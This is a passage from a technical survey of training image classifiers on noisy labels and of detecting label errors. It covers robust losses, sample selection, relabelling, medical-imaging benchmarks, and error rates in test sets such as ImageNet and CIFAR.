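The absolute error, Σⱼ |pⱼ − yⱼ|, meets this condition. The labelled class contributes 1 − p_y, and the probabilities of the other classes add up to the same amount, so the loss is 2(1 − p_y). Summed over all K labels, the loss is 2K − 2 for any prediction. Cross-entropy does not meet the condition. With three classes, its sum over the labels is 3.30 for a prediction of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), 4.27 for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and 9.23 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so a network that confidently disagrees with a wrong label can incur a very large loss.

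The proof is short. Under symmetric noise at rate e, the right label survives with probability 1 − e, and each wrong label appears with probability e/(K − 1). The losses for the wrong labels add up to C − L, where L is the loss for the right one. The expected loss on the noisy label is therefore

(1 − e)L + (C − L)e/(K − 1) = eC/(K − 1) + (1 − eK/(K − 1))L

This is a straight line in L with the same slope as in the majority argument, and the slope is positive when e is below (K − 1)/K. The classifier with the lowest average loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest average loss on noisy labels. The majority argument applies only to a learner that can find the best possible predictor, but this proof also works when the learner must choose from a limited set, such as linear classifiers.

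The guarantees are weaker when errors are uneven. Ghosh and colleagues show that if the noise rate varies between images but errors still spread evenly over the wrong classes, the loss remains tolerant when some classifier has zero loss on the clean labels. If the lowest possible clean loss is ρ rather than zero, training on noisy labels gives a clean loss of at most ρ/(1 − Ke/(K − 1)), where e is now the highest noise rate of any image. With ten classes and a highest rate of 45%, the bound is 2ρ. When errors depend on the class, absolute error is tolerant if some classifier has zero clean loss and images of every class get the right label more often than any single wrong one.

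Ghosh and colleagues call the requirement of zero loss restrictive, and it cannot be met when images are ambiguous. For any image, absolute error is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the label that image most often receives. Training with absolute error therefore leads the network to classify an image that is 55% cat but usually labelled "dog" as a dog, whereas forward correction with the right noise matrix would lead it to classify the image as a cat.

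### Why absolute error trains slowly

The theorems also do not rule out memorisation, because they concern the average over unlimited data. On a finite training set, a network that fits every label, including the wrong ones, has an absolute error of zero. In practice, the protection against memorisation comes from the gradient, 2p_y(p − y), which is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by twice the predicted probability of the recorded label.

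For the cat photograph with a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the cross-entropy gradient was about three times as long for the wrong label "truck" as for the right label. With absolute error, the lengths are 0.23 for "truck" and 0.52 for "cat", so the right label has the larger effect on training. But absolute error shrinks the gradient for any label with a low predicted probability, including right labels that the network has not learned yet. At the start of training with 100 classes, every label has a probability of about 0.01, and the gradients are only a fiftieth as large as with cross-entropy. Training is therefore slow, and the network may never learn correctly labelled but difficult images.

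Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy in 2018 as a compromise:

L = (1 − p_y^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

Generalized cross-entropy uses the loss (1 − p_y^q)/q, where p_y is the model's predicted probability for the given label. It approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals half the absolute error at q = 1. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p_y^q(p − y), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is the one-hot label. When p_y is 0.01, the factor p_y^q is 0.04 at q = 0.7, compared with 1 for cross-entropy and 0.01 at q = 1. At q = 0.7, the sum of the loss over all possible labels is not constant, as it is at q = 1, but for ten classes it stays between 11.4 and 12.9, so the loss retains part of the absolute error's guarantee against label noise. A higher q protects more against wrong labels but slows learning, and the best value depends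 on the noise rate and the number of classes.

Other researchers have kept the constant sum and looked for losses that train better. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) reviews several of them. Normalised losses divide the loss for the recorded label by the sum of the losses for all labels, which makes any positive loss add up to 1 across the labels. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* gives a general method for making a loss symmetric. Applying this method to generalised cross-entropy produces a family of losses that runs from absolute error to the unhinged loss, which is the only convex loss with a constant sum under the paper's assumptions.

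Symmetric cross-entropy, despite its name, does not meet the symmetry condition. It adds reverse cross-entropy, which is equivalent to absolute error, to ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is (a + bp_y)(p − y), where a and b are fixed weights. The a term keeps training moving on difficult images, but it also keeps pulling the network towards every wrong label, so the loss should delay memorisation more than prevent it.

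### Co-teaching and DivideMix

Networks usually learn shared patterns before they fit individual wrong labels, so early in training the wrong labels tend to have the highest losses. Selection methods use this by training only on the low-loss images. But a single network that selects its own training images tends to reinforce its mistakes. If it fits an image's wrong label early, that image gets a low loss and stays in the training set.

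Co-teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two networks with different starting weights. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Each network computes its loss on every image in the batch.
2. Each network selects the images with the lowest losses. The share it keeps starts near 100% and falls to one minus the noise rate.
3. Each network updates its weights using only the images that the other network selected.

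The two networks make partly different mistakes, so a wrong label that one has fitted may still have a high loss in the other. The method takes twice as much computation as ordinary training, and the user has to know or guess the noise rate.

DivideMix, published by Li, Socher and Hoi in 2020, estimates the split from the losses and also uses the rejected images. After a short period of ordinary training, each network repeats these steps:

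1. It computes the loss on every training image and fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses.
2. It computes the probability that each image belongs to the curve with the lower mean. If the curves are equally large, with means of 0.2 and 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, an image with a loss of 0.8 has a probability of 97%, and one with a loss of 1.1 has 50%.
3. It passes the split to the other network, which treats the likely correct images as labelled and the rest as unlabelled.
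4. For the unlabelled images, the networks' combined predictions serve as new targets. Training then blends pairs of images and their targets, following an existing method called MixMatch.

A correctly labelled image wrongly placed in the high-loss group can still contribute to training, because its new target may well be the right class. The method assumes that the losses form two groups and that the low-loss group is mostly correctly labelled. When many errors follow the same pattern, such as trucks labelled "automobile", the network learns that pattern as easily as a real one, and the two groups overlap.

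### Correct images with high losses

Low-loss selection also drops correctly labelled images that are hard to learn. An image of an unusual cat breed can have as high a loss as an image of a dog labelled "cat". Raising the loss threshold to keep more of the unusual cats also keeps more of the mislabelled dogs.

*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep correctly labelled but hard images by tracking how the network's confidence changes. In early training, the probability of an image's true class tends to rise faster than that of any other class, even if it is still low. If an image labelled "dog" shows a dog from a strange angle, the probability of "dog" rises fastest, but if it shows a cat, the probability of "cat" rises slightly faster.

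After every pass through the data, Pan and colleagues subtract the probability of each other class from that of the recorded label. They apply the Mann-Kendall test to these gaps, which compares every later value with every earlier one and counts how often the gap has risen. Gaps of −0.30, −0.26, −0.27, −0.20 and −0.15, for example, rise in nine of the ten comparisons, although the label is still less likely than the other class. The method selects images whose gaps all show a rising trend at the 1% significance level, and adds them to those chosen by another selection method.

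Pan and colleagues trained a small ResNet from scratch and used noisy validation labels to choose the final model. The table gives test accuracy after training on the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, and on CIFAR-100 with 40% simulated pair noise between similar classes. "Mixture" is DivideMix's selection step without the relabelling, and DIST is a 2023 method that sets a separate threshold for each image.

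| Method | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N, fine | CIFAR-100, pair noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.9% | 52.8% | 45.7% |
| Co-teaching | 85.2% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Mixture | 86.6% | 60.2% | 65.3% |
| Mixture with confidence tracking | 87.3% | 62.7% | 68.8% |
| DIST | 86.4% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| DIST with confidence tracking | 87.0% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

Selection gained seven to ten points over ordinary training on the human labels, and confidence tracking added another 0.6 to 2.5. Confidence tracking recovered many of the lost images, raising the share of correct labels that the mixture kept from 69% to 82%, averaged over four kinds of noise on CIFAR-100. The additional images improved accuracy less than that increase might suggest, and DIST gained nothing under symmetric noise, where losses already separate right from wrong labels well. When the training images were photographs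 from web searches, confidence tracking raised the accuracy of the full DivideMix method on 50 classes of ImageNet validation images from 74.7% to 75.2%.

Pretraining may matter more than the selection rule. On the fine CIFAR-100N labels, sample selection with a network trained from scratch scored 13 points lower than the pretrained ViT-S that Li and colleagues retrained without suspected label errors. The networks also differ in many other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to pretraining.

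### Replacing labels with predictions

Relabelling methods keep every image and change its target. The simplest, known as bootstrapping, trains on a blend of the recorded label y and the network's prediction p, λy + (1 − λ)p. With λ = 0.8, the gradient for every image is 0.8 times as large as with the recorded label alone, so bootstrapping weakens right and wrong labels equally.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning*, try to avoid this with two changes. After each pass, they blend the current target with the latest prediction. If the old target keeps a weight of 0.9 each time, the recorded label's share falls to 35% after ten passes and 12% after twenty. They also add a loss term that rewards confident predictions, so that the targets for images the network has learned well again put almost all the probability on one class. The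 method depends on the early predictions being mostly right, because the same term also makes the network more confident in its mistakes.

Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, learn a separate blending weight αᵢ, called trust, for each image. The target is αᵢy + (1 − αᵢ)p, and gradient descent adjusts αᵢ along with the network. The slope of the loss with respect to αᵢ is

−log p_y − H(p)

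where H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. Trust rises if the loss on the recorded label is below the entropy and falls if it is above. For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the entropy is 0.80. The loss on the label "cat" is 0.36, so its trust rises, while the loss on "truck" is 2.30 and its trust falls.

After five passes, Moturu and colleagues fit a mixture of three bell curves to the trust values and interpret the groups as wrong, ambiguous and correct labels. They relabel only the lowest group, because relabeling with two groups had changed many correct labels in borderline cases. For five passes the new targets are the network's probabilities, and after that they are its single most likely class.

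Moturu and colleagues tested LiNC on ten medical image datasets with symmetric noise, training only the last block and the final layer of a ViT-S pretrained on ImageNet. At 50% noise, average accuracy at the end of training was 80.2% with LiNC and 58.8% without it. At each method's best pass, the gap was much smaller, with 83.8% for LiNC and 81.9% for ordinary training. LiNC therefore helps mostly by removing the need to stop training at the right moment, which the researchers could identify only from the test labels.

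Relabelling can also introduce errors. On a set of tissue images with only 10% noise, LiNC lowered final accuracy from 95.4% to 91.5%. The mixture always returns three groups, so when few labels are wrong, LiNC relabels correct images. Moturu and colleagues warn that if an error recurs throughout a dataset, a network can confidently predict the same wrong label, and that rare classes or patient groups may be harmed most. They did not test LiNC on real label errors.

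### Ten methods on medical images

LNMBench, which Ma and colleagues published in December 2025, compares ten methods from all these families on seven medical datasets. Each method trains a ResNet-50 three times under symmetric, image-dependent or real clinical noise. The methods not yet described are:

- CDR, which updates only the weights that it identifies as important for fitting correct labels.
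- Co-teaching+, in which the two networks train only on images where their predictions differ.
- JoCoR, which trains two networks to agree and selects images with a low joint loss.
- CoDis, which selects likely correct images on which the two networks' probabilities differ strongly.
- DISC, which selects images by the network's confidence on two altered copies of each, and relabels some of the rest.

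The table shows average accuracy over the last five training passes. The simulated noise was added to PathMNIST, which has images of nine tissue types in roughly equal numbers. The last three columns show accuracy on datasets with real clinical labelling errors. DRTiD has 3,100 photographs of the retina, labelled by community health workers and later by experts, and Kaggle DR+ is a larger set of the same kind. Both have five grades of diabetic eye disease. CheXpert has chest X-rays with labels extracted from reports.

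| Method | Symmetric, 20% | Image-dependent, 50% | Image-dependent, 90% | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.0 | 56.5 | 15.1 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| T-Revision | 85.3 | 53.1 | 11.2 | 40.2 | 57.8 | 33.6 |
| VolMinNet | 88.0 | 54.0 | 13.6 | 47.5 | 54.2 | 28.6 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 90.9 | 56.2 | 16.2 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 40.5 |
| CDR | 89.7 | 59.1 | 15.8 | 50.8 | 67.9 | 38.0 |
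| Co-teaching | 89.6 | 86.5 | 15.5 | 38.3 | 62.4 | 35.3 |
| Co-teaching+ | 91.1 | 66.1 | 20.2 | 46.8 | 51.5 | 19.7 |
| CoDis | 89.2 | 86.1 | 13.6 | 41.8 | 52.1 | 34.3 |
| JoCoR | 83.1 | 54.5 | 16.0 | 41.3 | 63.1 | 35.0 |
| DISC | 87.8 | 82.1 | 4.8 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 31.4 |
| DivideMix | 91.4 | 82.4 | 7.7 | 41.1 | 54.0 | 21.2 |

At 20% symmetric noise, most methods beat ordinary training by a few points. At 50% image-dependent noise, Co-teaching, CoDis, DivideMix and DISC beat it by about 26 to 30 points, while the two matrix methods did slightly worse than ordinary training. This fits the theory, since both learn a single matrix for all images. Ma and colleagues also found that when symmetric noise rose above 50%, the error in VolMinNet's estimated matrix grew sharply and the method's accuracy fell.

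Every method failed at 90% noise. None could have been expected to succeed, because with nine classes the right label is less common than the average wrong one once noise exceeds 89%.

The methods ranked differently on the three clinical datasets. Symmetric cross-entropy and CDR beat ordinary training on all three, though often only slightly. Co-teaching, DivideMix and DISC did worse than ordinary training on all three, although Co-teaching had been the best method at 50% image-dependent noise. On PathMNIST, Co-teaching had also been given the true noise rate, which nobody knows for real clinical labels.

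### Rare classes and the choice of stopping point

Ma and colleagues trace much of this reversal to class imbalance. A network takes longer to learn a class with few examples, so the correct labels in that class have high losses and selection removes them, leaving even fewer examples. DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion images, has seven classes, one much larger than the others. At 20% image-dependent noise, Co-teaching kept almost all the correct labels of the largest class but discarded every correct label of two small classes early in training, and its accuracy on those two was zero. Its overall accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training.

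To test the effect of class imbalance directly, Ma and colleagues removed images from PathMNIST until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. At 50% image-dependent noise, Co-teaching's accuracy fell from 86.5% on the balanced set to 71.0%, while ordinary training stayed at about 55%. The removal also shrank the dataset by about three-quarters, so imbalance does not explain the whole drop. At 20% noise, Co-teaching and DISC did better than ordinary training overall but worse on the small classes.

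Overall accuracy can hide such failures. On DRTiD, DISC scored 45.2% overall, but its accuracy was near zero for every class except the first, "normal". Co-teaching failed completely on the last two of the five classes, apparently the most severe grades of disease. A screening program that relied on either method would miss the patients who most need treatment.

The comparison also depends heavily on when training stops. Ma and colleagues also report results for the model from the training pass with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels. At 50% image-dependent noise on PathMNIST, symmetric cross-entropy then reached 90.4%, slightly above Co-teaching's 89.6%, whereas it trailed by 30 points when training ran to the end. Ordinary training with early stopping reached 76.3%, so the robust loss added about 14 points. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that such losses work only at low noise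 rates therefore applies to networks that train to the end.

On the clinical data, early stopping made most of the methods unnecessary. Ordinary training with noisy validation reached 59.4% on DRTiD, more than any of the ten methods under the same rule. On Kaggle DR+ it reached 67.2%, within half a point of the best. On CheXpert, however, ordinary training reached only 34.3%, compared with 39.4% for VolMinNet.

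Ma and colleagues then modified DISC and DivideMix to protect small classes. Their version, MedSSL, softens the labels during the first passes, adds reverse cross-entropy to the loss on selected images, and sets a selection threshold for each class according to its size. It raised DISC's final score from 45.2% to 57.2% on DRTiD, from 54.0% to 68.5% on Kaggle DR+ and from 31.4% to 40.7% on CheXpert. These were the highest final scores on each dataset, but they beat the best unmodified method by at most 1.2 points, and Ma and colleagues designed the changes after seeing how methods failed on these same datasets. With noisy validation, the modified DISC reached 58.2% on DRTiD, about a point below ordinary training.

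## Finding wrong labels in training and test sets

A detector lists suspect labels for people to check, correct or delete. Training methods that tolerate wrong labels leave them in the dataset and do nothing about errors in the test set. Most detectors train a network on the noisy labels and look for images where its output conflicts with the recorded label. A detector's precision is the share of its flagged labels that are wrong, and its recall is the share of wrong labels that it flags.

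### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a detector that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Split the training set into four parts and train four networks, each on three of the parts. Use each network to predict the part it did not see. These predictions are called out-of-sample. A network that had trained on an image might have memorised its label and would then agree with it.
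2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all images that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each image to the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches several, take the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave the image out.
4. Count the images in a table by given label and likely true class. Images whose given label and likely class differ are the suspects.

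Here is the procedure on ten images, six labelled "cat" and four labelled "dog":

| Image | Given label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| 2 | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| 3 | cat | 0.85 | 0.15 | cat |
| 4 | cat | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |
| 5 | cat | 0.20 | 0.80 | dog |
| 6 | cat | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog |
| 7 | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
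| 8 | dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog |
| 9 | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | dog |
| 10 | dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |

The threshold for "cat" is the average of the first six cat probabilities, 0.60, and the threshold for "dog" is the average of the last four dog probabilities, 0.75. Images 5 and 6 are flagged as possibly mislabeled. Image 10 is not flagged, although the network gives "cat" a slightly higher probability than "dog", because its cat probability of 0.55 is below the cat threshold. Separate thresholds account for the network being more confident about some classes than others.

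The counts also give an estimate of the noise:

| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 2 |
| Dog | 0 | 3 |

Scaling each row to sum to the number of images with that label gives 3.6 and 2.4 in the first row, and 0 and 4 in the second. The estimated noise rate is therefore 24%, and an estimated 2.4 of 6.4 dogs, or 37.5%, carry the label "cat". Deleting the suspect images removes dogs but no cats from the training set, so Northcutt and colleagues give each remaining dog a weight of 6.4/4 = 1.6 in the loss.

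Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under four conditions. Labeling errors must depend only on an image's true class, each label must be most common among images of its own class, and no image may reach the thresholds for two classes. The predicted probabilities must also be accurate enough to keep every image on the right side of each threshold. Real predictions are less accurate. When the researchers gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, the method had a recall of 86% and a precision of 67%. Among the 50,000 images, it found 8,600 of the 10,000 wrong labels and also flagged about 4,200 correct ones. Deleting all the flagged images still raised accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%. At 40% noise, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 86.7%, but at 70% it rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%.

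On the ImageNet training set, the largest counts of flagged images revealed faults in the list of classes. The method flagged 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles and 539 labelled "tub" as bathtubs, and it showed that "maillot", a swimsuit class, is listed twice. When people checked 500 of the flagged images, they found a wrong label, overlapping classes or several valid labels in 58%, and the rest were false alarms.

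### Margins during training

Confident learning uses only finished networks. Because networks usually fit wrong labels late, the course of training also contains evidence. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, record the margin after each pass through the data, which is the score of the given label minus the highest score of any other class. For the cat photograph with scores of 1.95 for "cat", 0.69 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", the margin is 1.26 if the label is "cat" and −1.95 if it is "truck". The area under the margin (AUM) is the average over all T passes:

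AUM = (1/T) Σₜ (o_y − max over k ≠ y of oₖ)

A low AUM suggests a wrong label, but the right cutoff depends on the dataset. With 40% noise on CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore set the cutoff using images they deliberately mislabel. They add an extra class and move a random 1/(C + 1) of the images into it, where C is the number of original classes. With ten classes and 50,000 images, this is about 4,500 images. The network can fit these labels only by memorising them. They flag any other image as possibly mislabelled if its AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of this group. A second run with a different random group checks the images that were in the first group. Both runs stop about halfway through normal training, before the network memorises much.

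With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, deleting the images flagged as mislabelled cut test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% of a network trained only on the correctly labelled images. On the original CIFAR-100 labels, Pleiss and colleagues deleted 13% of the images, and error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet, they flagged under 3% of the images, and deleting them did not reduce error. They attributed the low percentage to careful annotation, but later checks found a far higher percentage of errors in the validation set, which was labelled by the same process.

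The method failed under 40% pair noise, where it reduced error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while a robust loss reached 16.0%. If 40% of bird images are labelled "dog", the network learns to give every bird image a probability of about 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog", so the wrong label scores only slightly below the right one. Images in the invented class have much lower margins, so a threshold based on them is too low to catch the mislabelled birds.

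### Entropy during training

The entropy of a network's predictions for an image usually falls as the network learns that image. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li and colleagues observed that entropy stays high for mislabelled images, whose labels conflict with what the network learns from similar images, but also for hard images with correct labels. To separate the two, they give the entropy a positive sign when the network's most likely class matches the label and a negative sign otherwise, then add up the values over all training passes. A hard image starts with negative values and later gains positive ones, while a mislabelled image stays mostly negative. The threshold for flagging an image is the average for an invented extra class, as in the AUM method.

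For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the signed entropy is 0.80 with the label "cat" and −0.80 with "truck". For (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the values are 0.11 and −0.11. A confident prediction that contradicts the label therefore gets a less negative value than an uncertain one, which seems backwards. In principle, the method could miss a mislabelled image that the network recognises easily throughout training.

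It still did better than the older methods in the tests. The table gives F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), on which a perfect detector gets 100. The first three rows have 20% simulated noise based on which classes a network confuses. The last two have real errors, judged against a majority of five radiologists for CheXpert and against the official labels for CIFAR-100N.

| Dataset | Confident learning | AUM | Signed entropy |
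|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 43.4 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| Retina photographs | 37.6 | 48.2 | 52.7 |
| Prostate tissue | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.2 |
| CheXpert | 68.9 | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-100N | 67.6 | 74.5 | 81.4 |

Without the sign, entropy scored only 45.1 on the skin lesions. Part of signed entropy's remaining lead may come from the network Li and colleagues used, CLIP, which was pretrained to match images with text. With an ordinary ResNet-50, signed entropy scored 57.6 on the skin lesions, almost the same as AUM, though it kept a clear lead on prostate tissue.

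A high F1 score is also easier to achieve when more labels are wrong. A detector that flags every label scores 33 at 20% noise and 57 on CIFAR-100N, where 40% of the labels are wrong. At 50% noise it scores 67, which is higher than the 43.3 that confident learning scored on the skin lesions. An F1 score of 59 at 20% noise is useful for deciding which labels to review first but is a poor basis for deleting labels automatically. If precision and recall were equal, four in ten deleted labels would be correct and four in ten errors would remain.

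### A comparison on aerial and satellite images

Detection scores do not show whether training on the cleaned dataset produces a better classifier. Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, measured both detection and classifier performance on UCMerced and EuroSAT, two carefully labelled collections of aerial and satellite images. They made 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the training labels wrong, spreading the errors evenly, over many wrong classes or over only a few. They compared confident learning, AUM and TopoFilter, which keeps images that lie in the largest cluster of their class in feature space and deletes outliers. They trained a new ResNet-18 on each cleaned set.

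Precision and recall ranged from about 0.4 to 1. At 10% noise, at most 1.8% of the labels left after cleaning were wrong, so every method found at least 84% of the errors. At 30% noise, at most 11.3% were wrong, so every method found at least 70%. Confident learning had the lowest recall in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset, noise type and noise rate, but it estimated the overall noise rate most accurately in half of them, because missed errors and false alarms partly cancel in the total. AUM and TopoFilter found more of the errors but tended to flag more correct labels. AUM's estimate of the noise rate was off by an average of 51% of the true rate on EuroSAT, compared with 8% on UCMerced.

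Cleaning improved the retrained classifiers at all but the highest noise rate:

| Noise rate | Average change in accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|
| 10% | +2.6 points |
| 30% | +11.2 points |
| 50% | +15.5 points |
| 70% | +4.1 points |

At 10%, the noise had lowered performance by 3.7 points, so cleaning recovered most of the loss. At 70%, cleaning made some classifiers worse, for two reasons. AUM and TopoFilter sometimes deleted over 90% of the training set, leaving too little to learn from. Kröber and colleagues also found that deletion no longer reliably lowered the noise rate when the errors fell on only a few classes. The majority argument explains this, because with EuroSAT's ten classes, about two wrong classes would share the 70%, and each would be more common than the right label at 30%.

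Kröber and colleagues did not test image-dependent noise, and both datasets are small and easy to classify. Their results support cleaning at moderate noise rates but do not show which method is best. TopoFilter gave the highest accuracy in 11 of the 24 cases and the lowest in nine.

### Errors in benchmark test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used test sets (six of images, three of text and one of sound). Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets, and chose the given label, the network's preferred label, both or neither. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label alone, so an image that showed both classes could count as an error.

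| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

Four in five CIFAR-10 labels flagged as wrong were actually correct. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognise. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the CIFAR-10H votes to estimate that 0.8% of the test labels are wrong.

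The figures in the table are lower bounds, because the crowd workers saw only flagged images. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed about one flagged and one unflagged image from each class. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since about 89% of the images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that close to 20% of all the labels are wrong. By this estimate, confident learning had flagged only about a quarter of the errors. The 20% includes images for which both labels are valid. Excluding those images, the error rate calculated from the expert reviews is about 9%.

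The researchers then tested 34 pretrained networks on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which most workers preferred the network's label to the given one. NASNet, a large network, ranked first when scored against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. None of the networks had trained on these images, but the training set came from the same searches and may contain the same systematic errors. A large network could fit those errors more closely. Northcutt and colleagues did not determine whether this explains the change in rankings, or whether the cause is the use of the validation set to choose settings or a sensitivity to the change of labels itself.

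The selection of images probably exaggerates the effect. An image could enter this group only if a ResNet-50 predicted a different label from the given one and the workers agreed with the prediction, which gives similar networks an advantage on the corrected labels. Thirteen networks showed the same trend on CIFAR-10, but the group had only 18 images there, so each image changed accuracy by 5.6 points. Over the whole ImageNet validation set, removing the errors left the ranking of the networks largely unchanged.

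### Relabelling ImageNet

Several groups have relabelled ImageNet's validation images instead of checking only those suspected of having wrong labels. For ReaL, published in 2020, people accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed. For ReImageNet, the latest full relabelling, Volkov and colleagues had annotators draw a box around every immediately noticeable object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They found no such object in 3.8% of the images.

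By Guo's count, 15.7% of the original ImageNet labels are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to ReImageNet. The two relabellings disagree on whether the original label is right for 14% of the images, which is more than the total share of labels that are wrong according to ReImageNet. Any single error rate for ImageNet therefore depends heavily on the relabelling rules.

Accuracy rises by up to 1.2% for supervised classifiers and by 5% to 6% for multimodal language models when they are scored against the ReImageNet labels. Some of the rise is automatic, because a prediction now counts as correct if it matches any of several valid labels. The supervised classifiers probably gained less because they had learned from ImageNet's own labels and already reproduced some of the patterns in them.

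Wrong labels are especially common among images that classifiers get wrong. Guo ran 66 supervised classifiers on the validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them misclassified. Of those with a definite ReImageNet annotation, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a valid label but showed several objects, and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object. Selecting images that every classifier misclassifies therefore finds wrong labels with fairly high precision, but it finds only about a fifth of them.

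Wrong labels matter for benchmarks built from images that models misclassify. ImageNet-Hard contains images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. According to ReImageNet, 32% of those taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A used a similar filter, but people then picked out clear pictures. About 10% of its images have wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet itself.

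### How wrong test labels distort a comparison

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 50 (5%) of them mislabelled. Model A is right about 98% of the images and model B about 96%. If the models' mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, each model scores about 95% of its true accuracy, because it loses credit for correct answers on the mislabelled images. A then scores 93.1% and B 91.2%. The gap shrinks only from 2.0 to 1.9 points, and A still ranks above B.

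The result changes if B has learned the same systematic errors that the test labels contain:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 950 correctly labelled images | 930 | 940 |
| Right answers on the 50 mislabelled images | 50 | 20 |
| True accuracy | 98% | 96% |
| Wrong labels reproduced | 0 | 30 |
| Measured accuracy | 93% | 97% |

B now appears to lead by four points, although it is really two points worse. If a model's answer on every mislabelled image is either the true class or the wrong label, its measured accuracy is

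a − 0.05 + 2v

where a is its true accuracy and v the share of test images on which it reproduces a wrong label. The factor of 2 arises because such an answer earns credit when it should lose it. A's lead of two points disappears if B reproduces wrong labels on just 1% more of the test images. A perfect classifier scores 95% on this test, and no model can score higher without reproducing some errors.

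Measured distortions have so far been much smaller than in this example. When Guo rescored models on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2), and none of the top ten models moved more than two places. But accurate models often differ by less than a point, and such small differences are unreliable when 5% of the test labels are wrong.

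### Deleted rarities, fallible reviewers and circularity

Detectors tend to flag rare but correctly labelled images, which a classifier needs according to Feldman's long-tail argument. Pleiss and colleagues compared their own detector with one based on repeated cross-validation, which deleted 27% of CIFAR-100, and test error rose from 33.0% to 38.2%. They also warn that automatic detection can create or amplify biases in a dataset.

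Human review avoids many such deletions, but reviewers also make mistakes. In the ImageNet check, crowd workers spent about five seconds on each image, while experts spent 67 seconds. The workers preferred the network's suggested label on 24.7% of the flagged images, compared with 17.7% for the experts. The experts more often answered that neither label fitted, so the suggestion seems to have swayed the workers. Some corrections were wrong even when all five workers agreed.

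Trained annotators can also lack the necessary knowledge. Volkov and colleagues changed one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a nearly identical snake, only after tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. Their annotators are not wildlife experts, and seeing model predictions while they worked may have influenced their decisions. In an earlier case study, they reviewed images on which their answers differed from those of the language model GPT-4o, and accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time. Models alone are not yet adequate reviewers. Two vision-language models that Guo used as judges found errors in only 4.0% of ImageNet-A, while a person who labelled the images without seeing the official answers found errors in 10%.

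Circularity is harder to avoid, because the detector learns from the labels it judges. Cross-validation hides each image's own label from the network, but the network can still learn an error that many images share. For example, a dataset might contain 5,000 trucks and the 5,000 cats from the earlier example, where 500 of the 600 black cats are labelled "truck". A network that can tell black cats from other images will give each of them a probability of about 0.83 for "truck", even if it did not train on that image. If it is 99% sure of all the other images, the thresholds for both classes are about 0.97. No black cat reaches either threshold, so confident learning flags none of the 500 errors. A detector that sorts images by the probability or margin of their label does worse, because it ranks the 100 correctly labelled black cats as the most likely errors. People who relabelled a random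 sample of 200 of the 10,000 images would come across about ten of the errors.

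## Labels changed by an attacker

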